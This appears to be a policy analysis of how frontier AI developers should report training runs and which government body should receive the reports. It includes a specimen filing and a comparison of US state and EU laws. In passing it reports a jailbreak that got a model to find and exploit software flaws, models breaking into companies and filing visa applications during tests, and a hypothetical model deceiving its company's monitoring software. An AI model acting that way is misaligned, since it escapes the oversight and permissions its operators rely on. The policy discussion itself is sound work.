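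ARI had already set out a detailed duty of this kind in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), though the October framework may differ. The duty would apply to companies that have started or completed a run of at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had taken over the work. ARI modeled this schedule on the quarterly and urgent reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. A new quarter or a change in the company's research would trigger the filing, so it would not be a training-run report, though much of its content could go into one.

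ARI wants companies to report figures that an auditor can check. The main figure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of several broad categories of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report the proportion of the AI's output that a person examined, and whether human oversight met a set standard. That standard includes whether people can and do intervene before the output is used in further work, and whether a supervisor can assess each action given the volume and speed of the output.

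At least one company already has numbers of this kind. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude takes a task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. Anthropic also disclosed that 90 per cent of the work involves Claude in some way. An honest company could therefore give either figure on a form that asked only how much of its development work "uses AI". The form has to define that term so that companies' answers are comparable.

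ARI's preferred measure, the share of compute spent on autonomous work, also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how a company classifies its training runs. A training run uses an enormous amount of compute whoever designed it, while an AI agent that writes the code for the run may use very little. The share would therefore look small if the company classed the run as human work, even if AI had made most of the research decisions, and would jump if the company classed the run as autonomous because an agent had launched it. Rates of human review are easier to interpret. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any given time. If each finished one piece of work a day and employees examined 1 per cent, they would read 300 pieces. Read strictly, ARI's standard would not allow this, because supervisors must be able to assess every action. But ARI also wants companies to report their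 sampling rates, so it evidently expects them to sample. A regulator would have to say what rate is enough, or begin by collecting the rates.

The decision this field would inform is still partly hypothetical. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if slowing AI development becomes necessary, the government should set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move resources from its riskiest research to safer work. Officials could not apply such a threshold without figures from the companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues are uncertain whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs, but want the government to be able to see what is happening in the meantime. ARI says that people disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress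 or stall, and that most of the evidence is inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

The cost of supplying the figures should be moderate for a company that already labels its computing jobs and logs its agents' work, and considerable for one that does neither. Anthropic chose to publish its headline number, which suggests that number is not very sensitive. A leaked breakdown by type of research would reveal more, because a competitor could see where automation was proving useful. ARI would keep the filings confidential and require public summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight.

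### How much to ask for

The argument for a minimal report is that information the agency won't use in any decision creates only work and risk. Companies have to spend hours collecting it, the agency has to guard it, and it may leak anyway. BIS described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Long reports can also make important information easy to miss. If fifteen companies each sent 100 pages a quarter, the agency would have 6,000 pages to read in a year.

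Two of the criteria that Fist and colleagues apply to new policies support this view. A policy should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A broad duty to hand over every test result could fail both criteria. A company that tests its models thoroughly would have more to report and more to lose in a leak than one that barely tests them.

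The argument for a broader report is that an agency cannot know beforehand what will matter. Regulators have a poor record of guessing. As Kolt and colleagues point out, early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address foundation models at all, so a reporting form based on those drafts would have had no place for the models that the Act's compute threshold now covers. BIS's 2024 questions had a smaller gap. They covered protection of the training process against "sophisticated threats", which in context means attackers, but did not mention the precautions that keep a model under test from reaching other people's computers. Two years later, Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests. An agency with a broader file on each company might have noticed earlier that such precautions were weak. It would also have a record from before the trouble began, which it could not collect afterwards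 if the company had thrown the evidence away.

That is a good reason for companies to keep the information, but a weaker one for the government to hold it. A law can require a company to keep full records for some years but send the agency only a short report, and let the agency demand the rest when it has a reason. The EU's documentation rules work roughly this way, and ARI proposes that developers keep internal records that examiners could consult. If a new danger appears, the agency can then ask every company the same question about its past runs. Anyone who stole the agency's files would get only the short reports.

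This arrangement is limited because the agency has to know enough to ask, and a 30-day deadline is too slow in an emergency. The regular report should therefore include some figures even when no immediate decision depends on them. Officials need these figures regularly from every company to spot a sudden change in the compute of planned runs or in the share of work that AI leads. The report should leave out the complete architecture and the sources of all the data, because an official can ask for them later and lose little by the delay.

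### Specific fields or general principles

A legislature could list the fields, or it could require companies to report whatever is relevant to safety. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare these approaches for regulating advanced AI as a whole. Specific rules give companies more certainty than general principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more, though they accept that some requirements could be rules from the beginning.

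Reporting is a strong candidate for that exception. Schuett and colleagues prefer principles partly because they assume that many safety practices are immature, so a regulator who prescribed one in detail might prescribe the wrong one. That risk does not apply to reporting a starting date, the number of chips or the number of copies of the weights. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited access to information and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest. Under those conditions, a duty to report "whatever is relevant" is hard to enforce, because the company decides what is relevant and the agency cannot tell what is missing. If the form has a field for each required fact, an official can at least see when one is blank.

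Principles work better for the parts of the report that call for judgement. No list of dangerous capabilities will stay complete for long, and a company that discovers an unexpected one should have to report it even if the form has no field for it. The agency can cover such cases with a general question about whether the company has learned anything about the run that would change a reasonable official's view of its risks. BIS's fourth topic served much the same purpose, but the bureau would have had to think of the specific question first.

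The fields can be set in statute or in regulations. ARI would put broad categories in the statute and leave subcategories, measurement methods and filing deadlines to regulations. This seems sensible for training-run reports too. An AI definition that only Congress can change will soon be obsolete, but an agency that can add any question it likes may end up with the long report that the companies feared. A statute could let the agency revise the form each year, provided that it publishes which decision each new field will inform and removes any field that nobody has used.

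### A specimen report

The sample report below covers the 90-day run on 100,000 chips. A fictional company files it on 20 April, the day it decides to go ahead with the run. A "low" mark means publication would do little harm, "medium" means it would mainly help a competitor, and "high" means it could substantially help someone steal, sabotage or misuse the model.

| Field | Entry | Sensitivity |
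|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | Example AI, Inc.; security duty desk, staffed day and night | Low |
| Planned compute | 3.1 × 10^26 operations, within 30 per cent | Medium |
| Dates | 1 May to 30 July | Medium |
| Cluster | 100,000 chips at one site in Ohio, owned by the developer; peak of 10^20 operations per second | Medium |
| Physical and cyber protections | RAND level 2; level 3 expected by 1 July; test machines have no internet connection | High |
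| Who holds the weights | None exist yet; from 1 May, two copies, both held by the developer in the United States | High |
| Architecture | Standard language model with 1 trillion parameters, all in use for each token; reasons in readable text | Medium |
| Data | 52 trillion tokens; no biological sequence data; papers on dangerous pathogens removed | Medium |
| Training methods and objectives | Pre-training only; reinforcement learning on software tasks planned from August, with a further notice to follow | Medium |
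| Expected capabilities | Much better at writing software and finding flaws in it; little change in biology | Medium |
| Red-team results | None yet; first tests on a saved copy on 15 June | Low now, high once there are results |
| AI's share of the work | AI led 20 per cent of the research tasks for this run; staff examined 5 per cent of its code changes | Medium |
| Anything else that bears on risk | Nothing known on 20 April | Low now, possibly high later |

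The company could probably complete this in a day or two, since most of the entries come from plans it needs for the run anyway. If the law used BIS's two steps, the first notice could end with the entries on protections. An official can already see from those entries that a very valuable model will spend its first two months at a security level that, on RAND's scale, would probably not stop a criminal syndicate. The official has eleven days left to offer help. The remaining answers could follow by 20 May, well before the first red-team tests.

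Each mark applies to a single entry. The page as a whole is highly sensitive, even though most of its rows are not, because someone who obtained it would know where the weights were, when they would be complete and when their protection was due to improve. An agency could lower the risk by storing the entries on the cluster and the protections separately from the rest, under a reference number instead of the company's name.

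## Which body should receive the reports

A reporting law has to name a suitable recipient agency, the public body to which companies must address their reports. An official who reads the specimen report on 20 April has eleven days to offer help before training starts, and whether the offer comes in time depends a good deal on where the official works. If the agency has no security specialists, its staff may not know what the entry on RAND levels means. Companies can also ignore its follow-up questions if it has no legal authority.

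### What the job requires

The agency has to compel companies to report, understand what they send, protect it and act on it.

A company has a reason to stay silent if it expects an unwelcome reply, so the agency needs legal power to demand a report, ask further questions and punish a refusal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill about incidents and dangerous capabilities, would let the Secretary of Commerce inspect records, take sworn testimony by subpoena and fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The agency's power also has to last, because companies have little reason to build a careful reporting process for a duty that may vanish at the next election. President Biden's order stood for less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it.

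To understand the reports, the agency needs people who can tell whether 100,000 chips and 90 days fit a claim of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and whether a planned stage of reinforcement learning calls for consulting a cyber specialist. It doesn't need many of them, because fifteen companies filing every quarter would send only sixty notices a year. It also needs secure systems, because records of every large training run in the country would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

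The agency must be able to act within days. It needs no special power to offer security advice or warn a company about an intruder, but it does need one to order a company to stop. The agency could leave such orders to another official if it can reach that official the same day.

Finally, the agency should have no mission that conflicts with this one. An agency that also promotes exports, buys AI or conducts espionage may use the reports for those purposes, and companies that expect this will report as little as the law allows. This criterion is hard to reconcile with the ability to act, since companies will also be guarded with an agency that can shut them down.

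### BIS and the Defense Production Act

BIS has the most experience. It sent the January 2024 survey, drafted the only American rule on training-run reports and already handles confidential filings from companies that export advanced chips. Its main weaknesses are that its power to compel the reports is disputed and that it also enforces export controls, which could affect the same companies.

The power would come from section 705 of the DPA, which lets the President obtain information and "require such reports" as are necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its managers. BIS has long used the section for compulsory surveys of industry.

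Supporters of standing reports can point out that the Act mentions reports and sets no limit on how often the government may ask for them. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that can find flaws in a power company's software plausibly falls within it. More recent evidence also supports BIS's argument that the military would come to depend on advanced models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says that about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million employees use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026).

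Opponents can reply that a survey is meant to support a study, which has an end, while the 2024 proposal would have required reports indefinitely. Many of the proposal's questions concerned dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons, which have little to do with whether industry can supply the armed forces. Section 705 also requires the government to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and BIS's catch-all fourth topic hardly defined either. Recent Supreme Court decisions would help a challenger. Since 2022 the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

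No court appears to have settled the matter, since BIS never finished the rule. A short notice giving the planned compute, dates, hardware and security of a run would probably survive a challenge, because it resembles an industrial survey and would take a company little time. The questions about safety tests are more open to challenge, though the government could defend those on cyber capabilities by citing critical infrastructure. Even a win in court would not give the duty a lasting basis. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and a president who dislikes the reports can stop asking for them.

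### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The objection that BIS has conflicting missions became much more concrete in June 2026. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was disabling two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) attributes it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) attributes it to BIS. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, so the two accounts are compatible. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June to withdraw the restriction.

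The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter relied on rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Those rules are tied to specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, which calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

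The immediate cause was a jailbreak. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In an interview summarised by Infobae, Michael said the controls came two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that the government regarded as compromised. There is no independent confirmation of this.

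The legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for concern, but call a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the letter targeted the models themselves without identifying any controlled output. It adds that BIS has said potential access to such output does not count as releasing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

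Keeping training-run reports away from BIS would not have prevented the order, because no company was filing them at the time and the government's information came from researchers outside Anthropic. But the episode would affect how a developer wrote its next report. The conflict is much worse for the detailed answers than for the first notice. A starting date and a number of chips give BIS little reason to restrict anything, but a red-team result showing that a model can find serious software flaws might, since similar information led to the worldwide withdrawal of a product in June.

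Congress could forbid the agency to use reports against the companies that file them, but how well this protected companies would depend on the exceptions. The AI Incident Reporting Act has such a ban, but it also lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security, which was the ground the government gave in June. A defender of BIS would add, with some justification, that the speed of the order was a strength, since a bureau that can only ask for cooperation by letter is of little use in an emergency.

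### CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is better placed to understand the reports. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and was renamed under President Trump. In the spring of 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its staff examine cyber, biological and chemical risks, so they are used to asking the questions a training-run report would raise. The companies already deal with them and have less to fear from a testing centre than from a bureau that controls exports.

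CAISI cannot compel anyone, however. Its agreements are voluntary and cover access to models for testing before release. A company that arranges a test reveals that a model exists, but possibly months after training began. The centre also lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware notes, and draft legislation to grant it has not passed. If Congress let CAISI demand reports and fine companies, the centre might lose some of the cooperation its testing depends on.

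Its leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days as director. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity to take the job. Any technically competent recipient agency will face this problem, because most people who have worked on very large training runs learned how at the companies that would be reporting. Rules on shareholdings, and on which companies' files a new recruit may handle, would be better than excluding such people.

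### The proposed Under Secretary for AI Security

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a new recipient within the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and companies' registrations, and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would judge whether developers were doing enough to prevent catastrophes. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO and give it unredacted records.

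Each IVO would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

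The Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, would have the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect at once, before the Secretary had made a full written finding, and last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. A provisional order and one final order could delay the example run, which involves 90 days of training, by up to 135 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

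This design has many strengths. A statute would establish the office, which would deal with one subject, and only staff with a specific need to know could read the reports. The government could act within days while giving reasons that a court could later examine. Under the bill, a company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and Congress would receive each order within three days.

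The main objection is that the office would lack independence. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, with no role for the Senate, and would have to consult that official before acting but could ignore the advice. The expert who read the reports would thus work for the Secretary, whose office restricted Anthropic's models in June. The bill tries to limit the Secretary's power by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the June order was based on a risk from foreign military intelligence services, so Commerce could argue that this was a different ground and issue the same kind of letter again.

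Funding is another weakness. The bill would let the Under Secretary collect fees to cover the cost of registration, but the main expense is hiring people who can assess frontier models. CAISI is the obvious source of such people, but the bill does not assign it to the new office.

More importantly for training-run reports, the bill would let the Secretary suspend the development of a model but would not require developers to tell anyone that development had started. A company could register and file its quarterly risk summaries without mentioning a particular run. An IVO might learn of a run from a company's records, but only if the company were large enough to need an IVO. The Under Secretary probably could not use regulations to require developers to report runs, because the bill grants rulemaking powers only on particular subjects. Rep. Trahan's office describes those powers as "narrow".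 Congress would have to add a reporting duty to the bill, which might take a single paragraph.

### Candidates outside the Commerce Department

**Homeland Security and CISA.** The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations defend their networks. If the main purpose of reporting is to get companies security advice, CISA is a natural recipient because it could also provide that help. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would give the department a larger role. According to Roll Call, the bill would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. A company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20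 million a day.

But CISA's expertise is in protecting computers, and much of a training-run report concerns what a computation will produce. The agency also depends on companies calling it when they have been attacked, and they may hesitate to call if CISA's parent department can fine them for what the agency learns. The kill-switch bill deals with models that have gone wrong, and CISA would not learn about a planned run through it.

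**The Energy Department** has the best combination of technical staff and secure systems. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, operate some of the world's largest computers and have kept secrets for decades. Their scientists could judge a claim about a computing cluster or a nuclear risk without outside help. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an AI evaluation programme in the department that would have required developers to supply information. But the department has a stake in the industry's success, because it also wants to advance American AI and its laboratories buy and build large computing systems with some of the companies that would be reporting. It would also need a new statute to compel reports, unless the President gave it the disputed DPA power.

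**The intelligence agencies** have secure systems and know the most about the foreign services that might try to steal model weights. If they received the reports, they could match the date and location of a training run with signs of an attack. But part of their work is breaking into computers, and a detailed account of a model's ability to find software flaws would help them do it. Developers would have trouble explaining to customers abroad why they were reporting their plans to an intelligence agency. The agencies also lack a general power to demand such reports from American companies. They would be more useful as advisers to a civilian recipient, which could pass them the information they needed.

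**A new independent agency** would have the least conflict between missions, because Congress could give it only this job. Congress made a similar separation in nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a separate commission. An AI agency would need its own law, budget, building and staff, which could take years and would be a lot to set up to oversee perhaps fifteen companies.

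A legally independent agency might also have little independence in practice. Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission as an independent agency. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the President's AI task force, who report to the President and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

### What the executive branch is building

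The administration has put most of its effort into arrangements that need no new law. Over the summer of 2026, the White House wrote a framework for overseeing the most powerful models and decided not to publish it. Companies could read the document at a meeting in early August but could not scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. People who had seen it said that it did not settle who would review models or which models it covered. One of them summarised the definition as the government telling industry that "you know when you're making a new" frontier model. A company might be able to work with that definition while relations are good, but an agency could hardly use it to justify a fine. Nothing in the Axios report suggests that the framework includes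 a duty to give notice of training runs.

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

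Michael, a vice chair, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI companies. Stan describes it as an early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, so it would collect incident reports. The incident most on the leaders' minds was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited it in October as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, MeriTalk (2026) reported. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports Kupor as saying that companies must notify the government when problems arise, and that officials would not rely on companies' own word that they had done their work.

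The task force's leaders can reach the President, which is a large advantage in a recipient. They could probably get an urgent report to the right people within hours. But they have no evident power to compel reports, and a president could dissolve the task force by announcement, just as it was created.

Michael's other job, at the Pentagon, also creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon is a major customer for AI, and he has said he prefers American open-source models. The Pentagon has also classed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting that decision in court, so it would be reporting its most serious problems to an official of a department it is suing. Michael says he expects to treat Anthropic like every other company in the task force's work. He has also said the government can use export controls against companies that do not cooperate.

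Little has followed so far. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that on 4 November Michael promised the government would set out, within a week or two, all the laws that already apply to AI companies. He presented this as a way to avoid "535 legislators" writing a rule that could kill the industry. The list does not seem to have appeared. It would be worth reading, because Michael has said that existing law is more than sufficient. If the task force wants mandatory reports without going to Congress, it will have to find the power in an existing statute. The DPA is the obvious candidate, but using it would revive the dispute over BIS's rule.

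On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. It will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This coordination is sensible for prosecutors, but a company's lawyers will ask whether a candid incident report could reach those prosecutors.

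On 3 December administration officials met the six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord in September. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by the same date. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a reporting channel to government.

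### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September, no text was public and the negotiators had not agreed who should test the models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts on testing. If she prevails, the bill could give CAISI or a similar body a firmer role, but the known terms concern finished models rather than training runs.

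Anthropic has shown US lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator that found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

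Anthropic's proposal uses the same threshold for harm as the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But the Act has the Secretary suspend a model before the company goes to court, while Anthropic's proposal requires the government to persuade a judge first. This would protect companies against another order like the one in June, an understandable aim given that Anthropic received that order. It would also take longer, and officials may not have the evidence a judge would need if they first hear of a model from an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

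Of these schemes, only BIS's dormant proposal would require companies to report training runs as such. Among current bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest, because it covers dangerous capabilities as well as accidents. If tests on a half-trained model showed that it could help attack critical infrastructure, the developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce, but it would have nothing to report before testing the model.

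| Scheme | Recipient | What triggers a report or other action | Training-run reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal, 2024 | BIS | A run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned | Yes, but not in force |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | A company offers a model for testing | No |
| White House framework | Unclear | The approach of a model's release | None known |
| Super Intelligence Force system | Not settled; Michael is building it | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems | No |
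| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | An incident or the discovery of a dangerous capability | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary for AI Security | Company size, incidents and a quarterly date | No |
| Kill-switch bill | Homeland Security | An emergency involving a model | No |
| Senate draft | Not settled | Not settled | None known |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | An evaluator finds an imminent risk | No |

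### Comparing the candidates

The next table shows how well equipped each body is to receive training-run reports. "Partly" means the body has some of what it needs or could borrow the rest.

| Candidate | Power to compel | Technical staff | Secure systems | Can act within days | Free of conflicting missions | Lasting statutory footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | For the bureau, but not for the reports |
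| CAISI | No | Yes | Partly | Advice only | Mostly | No |
| Under Secretary for AI Security | Only if Congress adds the duty | Must hire or take over CAISI's | Must build | Through the Secretary | Partly | Yes, if Congress passes the bill |
| Homeland Security and CISA | Not for training runs | Security, but not training | Yes | Yes, for security help | Partly | Not for this job |
| Energy Department | Not without new law or the DPA | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Partly | Not for this job |
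| Intelligence agencies | No | Partly | Yes | Warnings only | No | Not for this job |
| New independent agency | If Congress grants it | Must hire | Must build | If Congress allows it | Yes | Yes, once it exists |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Borrowed | Borrowed | Yes | No | No |

Congress can give almost any of these bodies legal power and permanence, and can fund staff and secure computers. Removing a mission that an agency already has is much harder, which is a reason to prefer a new office to BIS or the intelligence agencies. The proposed Under Secretary's office is the only new one with a detailed bill. It would be much better suited to receiving the reports if Congress added a duty to report training runs, moved CAISI's testers into it and required Senate confirmation of its head. Congress should also close the gap that would let the Secretary use export controls to bypass the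 bill's emergency procedure.

An administration that wanted reports before Congress acted would have to start with BIS, because no other candidate agency has tried to require them. It could reduce both the legal risk and the conflict by asking only for the short first notice and having CAISI's staff read it. Willing companies could then give the more sensitive answers to CAISI under their existing agreements.

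## One recipient or several: states, the European Union and sharing between agencies

A federal agency would be one of several bodies collecting reports from AI companies. California already collects incident reports, New York and Illinois will start on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission collects notices of large models. How these bodies coordinate affects how much a company has to repeat and how many offices hold its secrets.

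With a single recipient, the company reports to one agency and no other body has a right to the report. With a single entry point, the company also files once, for example on a website, but several agencies receive the filing and each keeps its own powers. With parallel duties, the company files separately under each government's law. American companies currently have parallel duties, although *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that the three state laws appear to be a deliberately coordinated set.

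### What each body receives

The three state laws apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on "large" developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but none of the laws requires a training-run report.

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report its date, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.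 They publish their safety frameworks and release-day transparency reports on their own websites but do not have to file them with the office.

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires the same internal-use summaries as California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially.

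**Illinois** has two recipients. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. Only that agency receives the internal-use summaries and a yearly disclosure statement. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and send both recipients a redacted copy of the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

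In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of a model that has passed 10^25 operations or is going to. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the scope of this duty depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that the unclear scope may be part of the reason.

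| Recipient | Incident reports | Other filings from developers | Notice of a large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries | No |
| New York office | Within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries; disclosure statement | No |
| Illinois agency | Within 72 hours | Internal-use risk summaries; disclosure statement; redacted audit from 2028 | No |
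| Illinois Attorney General | Within 72 hours | Redacted audit from 2028 | No |
| European Commission and its AI Office | Yes, but the scope is disputed | Technical documentation on request | Yes, for models that will be sold in the EU |

The states define an incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model generally counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A catastrophe that a model helps to cause, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, can count even if nobody is hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that can be any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. California's Office of Emergency Services might therefore hear of the emergency two weeks after a local police department did.

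### One developer under all four laws

Suppose Example AI, the fictional company in the specimen report, starts its 90-day run on 1 May 2027. Its revenue is above $500 million, its cluster is in Ohio, and its engineers work in California and New York. It releases the model in the United States and the EU on 1 October.

The company decides on the run on 20 April, so its notice to the Commission is due by 4 May. When training begins, it becomes a frontier developer in California, whose definition covers a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, but it has nothing to file there. It needs a disclosure statement in New York because some of the development takes place there. If it filed one for an earlier model, it doesn't need another for the new run, which doesn't change its owners or contacts. It may not need an Illinois statement until it deploys the model there in October.

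On 10 August, after training has finished, staff find that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software during ordinary work, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of incident that counts under the state laws before it has done any harm. The company must report it to New York and to both Illinois recipients by 13 August, and to California by 25 August. All four reports would contain the same date, reasons and short description. The AI Office might get no report, because the AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by the harm they have caused. If thieves had instead copied the weights that day and no harm had followed, none of the three state laws would have required a report.

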